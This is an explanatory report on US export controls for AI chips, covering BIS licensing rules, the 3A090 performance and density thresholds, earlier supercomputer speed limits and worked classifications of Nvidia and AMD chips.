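# Controlling AI chips by technical performance thresholds: the non-proliferation case, the industry objections and the dispute among US agencies

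## How the United States controls the export of a chip

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before sending certain advanced processors to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first in October 2022, mainly targeting China, and has changed them every year since. BIS identifies the chips mainly by how fast they calculate, how much computing performance they have for their area, and how quickly they move data. In its first major revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said the controls were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, without undercutting American leadership in technology. Officials, chip companies and researchers disagree about whether the controls succeed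 in restricting those exports and whether they damage American leadership.

### AI chips and AI models

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. An ordinary computer's central processor has a modest number of powerful cores, each working through a varied list of instructions. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. This suits AI models, because most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. One arithmetic unit would need a million steps to do them, but 10,000 units could finish in 100 steps.

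The numbers also have to reach the arithmetic units in time, or the units sit idle. Designers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data much faster than the memory in an ordinary computer. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which use similar arithmetic to draw images, and lawyers and journalists often still call them GPUs.

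Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the chips at the center of the US rules but do not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips, largely in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains what the chips are for. An AI model is a software program made up of a series of mathematical operations. Developers first write its architecture in computer code, and at that stage its outputs are largely meaningless. They then train it by feeding in large quantities of data, while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. After many rounds of adjustment, the model becomes useful. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of AI chips working together.

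Running a trained model, called inference, means using its finished weights to answer users' questions. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a company with millions of users produces answers all day and also needs many chips for inference. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

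### The regulations, the list and the country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which provides for a list of controlled items and for license requirements on their export. The act also lets BIS issue a rule without first publishing a proposal and asking for comments, and BIS used that power to issue *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Most of its chip rules have been interim final rules, which bind companies at once or within weeks and are open to comment afterwards. The October 2022 rule drew 43 comments that BIS counted as responsive, and BIS answered those about AI chips a year later in the text of the revised rule.

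The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in dual-use goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR can require a license for an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. A distributor in Singapore that resells an Nvidia chip to a buyer in Shanghai is reexporting it and has to ask BIS for permission, just as Nvidia would.

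BIS keeps the items that need specific controls on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers, and the letter after it gives the type of item, such as A for equipment and components, D for software or E for technology. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips and paragraph .b a band below them. BIS added paragraph .c, for high-bandwidth memory, in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Computers and servers that contain the chips fall under 4A090. Some goods, such as encryption devices, already had an entry elsewhere on the list for another reason. BIS added paragraphs ending in .z to those entries to identify the versions that contain a controlled chip.

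Whether a company needs a license depends on the chip's destination as well as its classification. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group A contains partners of various kinds, and group D contains countries of concern, with subgroups for the type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5, along with Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately.

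In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. By late 2026 the requirement applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

An exporter also needs a license to supply any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the delivery takes place. A sale to the German subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a license, as a sale to its parent would. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for such sales.

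### Needing a license and getting one

A license requirement only obliges the exporter to apply for permission. The license review policy, which BIS also writes into the regulations, determines how officials treat the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. In its 2023 revision, BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips bound for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations where exporters needed a license. BIS decides on applications together with other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State.

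BIS has written license exceptions that let exporters make some sales without applying for the license normally required. These are standing permissions with conditions. One created in 2023, Notified Advanced Computing, allows exporters to ship certain less powerful chips after they notify BIS.

BIS can change its review policy without changing the license requirement. It did so on January 15, 2026, for the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips, such as AMD's MI325X. An exporter still needs a license to send an H200 to China or Macau, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, provided the chip stays below limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its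 users to keep prohibited parties from reaching the chips over a network.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples of the chips before export. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped directly from a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more license applications a year after the change, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

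### Chips from foreign factories

US law can apply to an Nvidia chip that travels from a plant in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four kinds of item within US jurisdiction: goods of US origin, goods that leave from the United States, foreign goods with more than a minimal share of US content, and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment. The minimal share is generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations under sanctions.

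The last ground is the foreign direct product rule. A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or piece of software, and BIS extends the term to the output of a plant whose essential equipment depends on US technology. The product need not contain any American parts. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a wholly foreign item can qualify if it follows an American design, if its makers used American design software, or if they made it on equipment that Americans designed. TSMC relies on American equipment, and Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, so those chips fall within the rule wherever TSMC makes them.

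Here too, a chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a license for a particular sale. When an Nvidia chip goes from Taiwan to a Japanese company in Japan, it is subject to the EAR, but the seller ordinarily needs no license. The Japanese company does need one if it wants to resell the chip to China. Under the version of the rule now in force, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so inside a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

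BIS also applies the system to the factories' own customers. It presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a, and a foundry such as TSMC must overcome that presumption before it can treat a chip as uncontrolled. Since November 2026, a foundry has needed a license to ship an advanced chip in that class to any destination unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or recognizes the designer as authorized.

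### The rules since October 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS releases the first rule, which requires licenses to send advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS announces a revision with new performance measures, more countries and a worldwide requirement for companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau |
| December 2, 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory |
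| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights, and never enforces it |
| April 2025 | The US government requires a license for exports of Nvidia's H20 to China, then reverses course that summer and agrees to grant licenses |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau |
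| November 19, 2026 | BIS publishes a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centers and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements and planned to rescind them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older controls on China and other countries stayed in force throughout. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it but kept one important part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

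Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within the 2023 limits. The government controlled it without publishing a new rule, using BIS's power to inform an individual company that specified items need a license. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would grant licenses. The license requirement stayed in place, but officials changed how they planned to treat applications.

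The November 2026 rule restricts remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it. BIS had earlier advised that the EAR did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are destined for a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set quantity of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An operator that starts to offer such access after the chips arrive also needs a license, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country.

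The same rule requires a license for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau when the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license to continue. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

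## Why define an AI chip by its performance

An exporter has to know whether BIS controls its chip to work out whether it needs a license. Officials can control exports by naming products, naming buyers, forbidding uses, looking at what a company designed or marketed a chip for, or setting a limit on something they can measure. US officials have used all five methods on chips, often in combination, but since October 2022 they have relied mainly on measurable limits.

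### One chip under five kinds of control

A rule that names Nvidia's H100, a data center chip, is clear about what it covers. But it leaves out an AMD chip of the same speed, and Nvidia can avoid it by selling a slightly different chip under a new name. The US government came close to regulating a chip by name in April 2025, when it told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a license. Such a notice works quickly but binds only the company that receives it.

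Officials can instead name buyers, as BIS does in its Entity List of organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. Nvidia could then sell the H100 to everyone else. Exporters lose little business this way when the buyers of concern are few and well known, but a listed buyer can set up a new company or go through a reseller. The headquarters test that BIS added in 2023 closes part of that gap without a list. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote in its analysis of the 2023 rule that BIS would probably refuse a license to send an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

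A ban on particular uses comes closest to what officials worry about. It would let a Chinese hospital buy H100s to read scans and stop a weapons laboratory from buying them to design missiles. But the chip does the same multiplications for both, and the exporter cannot see what it is computing once it is running in a data center abroad.

Since 2023 BIS has also considered whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for data centers. Officials and exporters' lawyers look for features that only a data center needs, such as a socket for a very fast connection. They also read press releases and data sheets, so the test depends partly on what the chip's own designer writes. The H100 meets the test. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, does not, although it can do much of the same arithmetic.

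A measurable limit lets officials decide whether a chip is controlled without relying on its name, its buyer or its marketing. In October 2022 BIS set a limit of 4,800 on what it now calls total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 is far above that limit, and so is any other company's chip with the same specifications. But a chip at 4,700 would be below it, and a buyer might get the same work done by using more of them.

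### The case for a number

A numerical limit applies to every maker, including companies that did not exist when BIS wrote the rule. It also covers chips not yet designed, which a list of names cannot do. An exporter can usually tell from the data sheet whether a chip exceeds the limit, without investigating its customer's intentions.

Checking is harder at the factory. TSMC receives a design as a file of shapes to print, and CSET notes that foundries lack the technology to work out a chip's speed from such a file. They have to rely on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore gave foundries a cruder test, which requires them to investigate further if a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

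The case for defining AI chips by performance is weakest where it assumes that a chip's measured performance tracks the capability officials care about. BIS said in 2023 that it was worried about chips for training the most advanced models, which could help with targeting, missile guidance and cyberattacks. Speed describes a single chip, but the ability to train such a model also depends on how many chips a developer has, how it connects them, and the quality of its software and data. CSET compared more than 100 chips with the 2023 limits and found that the limits also covered fast gaming chips and slower data-center chips that developers do not need for the most advanced models.

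Critics also point out that researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computation, so a fixed limit protects less every year. Aarne and Petrie (2025) respond in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on how countries might jointly supervise AI chips. They argue that the same improvements also help developers who have more chips, so those developers stay ahead. This is a good answer if the aim is to preserve a lead, but a much weaker one if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of someone's hands, because the computation needed for that ability falls no matter who is ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect the leading developers to use their better models for defense and want governments to keep renegotiating the limits.

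They still think a technical definition is workable, and they cite the US rule as evidence. They write that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after BIS revised its definition in October 2023. That suggests the new definition covered the chips buyers wanted, since buyers had begun breaking the law to get them.

### What makes an AI chip different

A limit on speed is useful only if AI chips differ from other chips in ways that appear in their specifications. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, lists parallel arithmetic, fast memory and the use of less precise numbers among these differences. AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than central processors for AI work. Khan and Mann equate a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of improvement in central processors at the historical pace.

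Precision matters because arithmetic on longer numbers takes up more space on a chip. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, since small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. AI models tolerate rounding well, so developers commonly train them with 16-bit numbers and often run them with 8-bit or shorter numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers, so a designer who halves the length can fit about four times as many multipliers into the same area.

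The speed of the links between chips matters too. Chips training a large model together exchange results after every step, and if the links are slow, they spend much of their time waiting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. They warn, however, that developers are getting better at training across separate sites, so several clusters of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together.

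BIS initially counted link speed too. It dropped that measure in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China around it.

### Gaming cards and general processors

Gaming cards are the hardest case because a speed limit alone cannot separate them from data-center chips. Aarne and Petrie judge that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-center chips, and are arguably better value. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the limit from 4,800 to 1,600 in 2023 to stop buyers from using larger numbers of slower data-center chips. On its own, a limit of 1,600 would also have caught ordinary gaming cards and data-center chips that makers had already discontinued. BIS therefore added the "designed or marketed" test and a measure of performance relative to chip area, which separates new designs from old ones.

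Under the 2023 rule, a gaming chip's speed did not trigger a license requirement if its total processing performance was below 4,800. Faster gaming chips, such as the RTX 4090, qualified for a license exception. A seller could send an RTX 4090 to ByteDance's British subsidiary without a license, but had to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping one to China.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer cards. Large companies do not use them at scale, for legal and practical reasons, and anyone trying to buy enough for a large cluster would attract attention. They admit that the exemption would give malicious users access to small amounts of computing power. If that proved dangerous, new restrictions would do little about the cards people already own.

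Khan and Mann define AI chips by type, as graphics processors, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture, and single-purpose chips, provided the chip specializes in AI calculations. They leave out central processors because these are too slow for advanced AI. That was sensible for a research report, but in a regulation it would let a company avoid controls by adding AI circuits to a chip and still calling it a central processor. The "designed or marketed" test does not help here either, since companies openly sell many central processors for data centers. A performance threshold covers such a chip once it is fast enough, whatever the company calls it.

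### The speed limits on supercomputers

The United States had already spent decades controlling computers by speed. In the early 1990s officials adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, which they expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer in 1991 and raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, India and Russia, and exporters needed a license to sell computers there above these limits:

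| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for other buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose about 27-fold in a little over six years, because ordinary commercial machines kept catching up with it. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer argued in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy at the Close of the 20th Century* (1998) that a speed limit makes sense only within a certain band. It has to be above the speed of machines so common, small and easy to resell that no government can keep track of them, and below the speed that important military calculations require. They found that the bottom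 of the band was rising quickly, so any fixed limit would soon be too low to enforce.

In September 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the decision behind the 1996 limits. Officials had relied on an earlier study by Goodman's team, but the office found that the study gave little empirical evidence that computers of that speed were uncontrollable. The office also faulted officials for not assessing how countries of concern might use faster machines. In December 2000 it called the system ineffective because the limits applied to individual computers, so a buyer could link many slower machines into a cluster that was faster than the limit allowed.

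BIS replaced the measure in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives extra weight to processors that apply one operation to a whole row of numbers at once. The limit started at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and had reached 29 trillion by late 2018. This measure suited computers for weapons simulations but was a poor guide to AI chips, whose advantage comes largely from calculations on shorter numbers that the measure ignores.

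### The first proposals for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed AI chips as a separate possible target for export controls. Congress had just told the government, in the Export Control Reform Act, to identify "emerging" technologies essential to national security. On November 19, 2018, BIS published 14 broad categories and asked the public how to define such technologies. The artificial intelligence category had 11 entries, including neural networks and deepfakes, and the last was "AI chipsets", with no definition, speed or example.

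The notice allowed 30 days for comments. In a letter published by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), a group of trade associations called this too short for such a range of technologies. BIS extended the deadline to January 10, 2019. In its comment, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) argued that the exercise did not cover chips, because the law defines "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whereas a chip is a commodity. The association accepted that the government could control commodities under other parts of the act, but it wanted BIS to consider controls on particular transactions, uses and users before imposing lists on the whole industry. It said that American companies had about half of the world chip market and that foreign competitors could supply whatever Americans could not.

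CSET also advised against controlling chips. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, its director, Matheny (2019), called them "not currently desirable points of export control" because he expected China to respond by making its own. He thought AI software was hard to define in law, and that careful researchers would share too little while reckless ones exploited the ambiguity. He recommended instead controlling the equipment that makes chips, which he considered relatively easy to define and track. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold more than 90 percent of it.

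Matheny's main example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. He wrote that the United States had stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors to China for it, so China used processors of its own design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. He dated the export block to 2016, but the article he cited is from April 2015. The example is also weaker than he suggested, because the blocked processors were for an upgrade to another Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, and Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for years. The block probably encouraged that work but did not start it.

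The CSET researchers who developed these ideas agreed on targeting equipment but differed in scope and confidence. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) looked only at the supply chain for AI chips and identified photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as the main choke point. Khan proposed a measurable limit for the machines rather than the chips, based on the size of the features the machines can print. Machines that could print features of 45 nanometers or smaller were already on the control lists, but governments often granted licenses for them. Khan suggested that governments could refuse most of these licenses.

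Khan's reasons for the figure fit the band that Goodman's team described. A Chinese company was already developing 90-nanometer machines, so controls at that level might only help it win customers, and AI chips made with them would be too slow to matter. But he also warned that equipment makers would lose revenue and might move abroad, and that China might retaliate.

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) considered software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking equipment. He called for strict controls on equipment and opposed new ones on general AI software. He thought the equipment controls should come first, because China would build its own chip industry if the United States restricted chips while China could still buy the machines to make them. Until the equipment controls were in place, he wanted only narrow restrictions on particular uses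 and users of chips.

Khan and Flynn (2020) then combined their views in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, recommending that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse by default to license the critical equipment. They estimated that this would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent when they gave more weight to advanced chips. The democracies would keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use, so that Chinese factories gained no customers, but would withhold chips from its military and surveillance agencies.

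None of these papers proposed a speed threshold for AI chips. The government's first control on an AI product in this period did not use one either. From January 2020, it required a license to export certain AI software for satellite imagery (Bown 2020). When BIS set a speed threshold in October 2022, it restricted chips and chipmaking equipment in the same package. That met Flynn's condition that chip controls should not be imposed alone, but it also stopped many of the commercial sales that he and Khan had wanted to continue.

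## The measures in use: processing performance, density and bandwidth

BIS has changed how it measures AI chips several times since October 2022, but every version has included a measure of speed, currently total processing performance (TPP). BIS also divides TPP by a chip's area to find its performance density, and since late 2024 it has used measures of how quickly memory delivers data.

### Total processing performance

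The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It is a short formula, which an exporter works out for each processing unit on the chip before adding up the results:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the product (D = A × B + C). Chips multiply tables of numbers by repeating this step many times. In 2017 Nvidia introduced the Tensor Core, a circuit that multiplied two 4-by-4 tables and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The result has 16 entries and each takes four multiply-accumulates,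 so the circuit did 64 per tick.

The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The doubled figure therefore usually matches the TOPS (trillions of operations per second on whole numbers) or teraflops (the same for numbers with a fractional part) listed on a chip's data sheet.

Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. Its 432 Tensor Cores each do 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, at 1.41 billion cycles per second. That comes to about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 312 teraflops, because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives the TPP.

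The last step, multiplying by bit length, puts chips that work with numbers of different lengths on one scale. The A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 and 312 × 16 both equal 4,992. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law, a popular estimate of Nvidia's progress, for leaving out this kind of correction. The estimate mixes 16-bit speeds with speeds for numbers as short as 4 bits, which gives a rate of progress nearly double the one they find.

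The correction is only approximate. Multipliers for shorter numbers are much smaller, so a chip built only for 8-bit numbers could in principle have twice the TPP of one built for 16-bit numbers on the same area of silicon. Mainstream chips handle several lengths and tend to double their speed each time the length halves, which keeps their TPP about level. If a chip's TPP varies with length, BIS uses the highest value. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, TPP is calculated with the longer one.

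TPP is a theoretical peak, and real programs run slower. BIS tells exporters to use the highest speed that the maker claims in its manual or brochure, so they can classify most chips without testing them. They must exclude any speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut for data that contains many zeros. Since 2020 Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to double their peak speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the doubled speed. It lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, which would give a TPP of 31,664. Without sparsity the speed is 989.5 teraflops and the TPP is 15,832.

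A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a chip into pieces. CSET explains that exporters must calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, because BIS defines an integrated circuit broadly. Two chips, each with a TPP of 3,000, together count as 6,000 if the maker mounts them on the same board.

### Performance density and the limits in 3A090

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a packaged chip can contain several. BIS counts the full area of every logic (processing) die made with non-planar transistors. These stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat, and factories generally use them in processes of 16 nanometers or below. According to CSET, Commerce Department official Thea Kendler clarified in November 2023 that the area includes caches, the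 small stores of fast memory on a logic die, but not separate memory stacks such as HBM. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by packaging it with more memory or with a cheap die from an older process.

Density distinguishes newer chips from older ones because newer designs and manufacturing processes get more operations out of each square millimeter. They usually also use less energy per operation, which makes training cheaper.

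A chip falls under paragraph .a of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, whatever its density, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers two overlapping bands below that. One runs from a TPP of 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. The other starts at a TPP of 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For data center chips, the result is:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to below 3.2 | Density 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
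|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not in 3A090 | Not in 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not in 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

A chip with a TPP of 3,000 stays out of 3A090 only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,875 square millimeters of advanced silicon. The largest die that current equipment can normally print is about 860 square millimeters, so the designer would need at least three dies to provide the performance of a fraction of one modern die. At a TPP of 2,000, the density limit is 3.2, so the chip needs just over 625 square millimeters, which fits on one large die.

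Data center chips in paragraph .b qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. Chips below all the limits usually stay on the control list under another entry, 3A991, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. In its 2023 revision, BIS set the minimum for the relevant paragraph of 3A991 at 8 trillion operations per second.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under paragraph .a but qualify for license exceptions.

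### The October 2022 version

The first rule had no density measure. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it had both a processing speed of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated in almost the same way as TPP, and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counted across all its connections in both directions except those to memory. The A100 just met both limits, with a speed of 4,992 and links to other Nvidia chips that carry 600 gigabytes per second. BIS probably chose the limits to cover it.

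Because a chip had to reach both limits, its maker could avoid the control by slowing the links and leaving the processor alone. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it sold in China. When BIS dropped the transfer-rate limit in 2023, it kept 4,800 as the processing performance at which a chip falls under paragraph .a with no further condition. BIS said it rewrote the entry partly to simplify the calculations, after companies complained about the rule's complexity.

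### Six chips against the limits

The speeds below are the makers' published peaks for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The H100 and H200 figures are for the versions made for Nvidia's own server boards.

| Chip | Speed (teraflops) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | .a, on TPP alone and also on density |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | .a, on TPP alone and also on density |
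| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | .a, on TPP alone and also on density |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,918 | About 2,400 (estimate) | About 8.7 | .a, on TPP alone and also on density |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | .a, but eligible for license exceptions as a gaming card |
| Nvidia L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 295 | 6.6 | .a, on density |

The A100's density, 6.04 before rounding, is just above the limit of 5.92. A smaller chip with the same technology would therefore also fall under paragraph .a if it had at least about a third of the A100's speed. The L4 is one such chip, made for running models and processing video in data centers. It is less than half as fast as the A100 but has a higher density.

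The performance density of AMD's MI325X depends heavily on which dies count. The chip has eight processing dies of about 115 square millimeters each, on top of four base dies of about 370 square millimeters each, which hold cache and connections. These areas are outside estimates, because AMD's data sheet doesn't give any. Both kinds of die are made with non-planar transistors, so under Kendler's clarification the base dies appear to count. Without them, the density would be about 22.7 instead of 8.7. The MI325X's TPP is high enough that its classification is the same either way, but a slower chip with this layout could change category.

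The RTX 4090 is more than twice as fast as the L4, yet exporters face lighter rules for it because Nvidia sells it for games. The RTX 4070 Ti, another gaming card, uses the same silicon as the L4 but runs it faster, with a TPP of about 2,570. It is outside 3A090, while the L4 is under paragraph .a. Under the October 2022 rule, neither the RTX 4090 nor the L4 was in 3A090, because both connect to the rest of the computer through an ordinary slot that is far slower than the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes per second.

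### Memory bandwidth and running a model

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and density because they contain the same processor, but the H200's memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The higher bandwidth has little effect on the arithmetic in much of training but a large effect when the chip is generating a model's answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip generally has to read all the model's weights from memory but do only about two operations per weight. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200 can read those weights about 69 times a second, so it can write at most about 69 tokens a second for one user. Its processor could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second, so it is idle most of the time.

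Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can then produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, so memory often remains the limit. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. Some work for users also depends mainly on TPP, because the chip processes the tokens of a long document together when a user submits one. Some training now depends heavily on memory, because developers have models write large numbers of practice answers and reward the good ones.

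Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data center chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, ten years would multiply speed by about 127 and bandwidth by about 8. A limit on speed alone therefore leaves out memory bandwidth, which increasingly determines how well a chip runs models.

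### Limits on memory stacks and on the H20

Paragraph .c of 3A090, the December 2024 control on memory, covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2. This measure is the bandwidth of a memory stack or package in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimeters. A stack of HBM3, which many AI chips use, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from about 121 square millimeters, a density of nearly 7. A typical memory chip for a graphics card delivers about 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimeters, a density of about 0.4.

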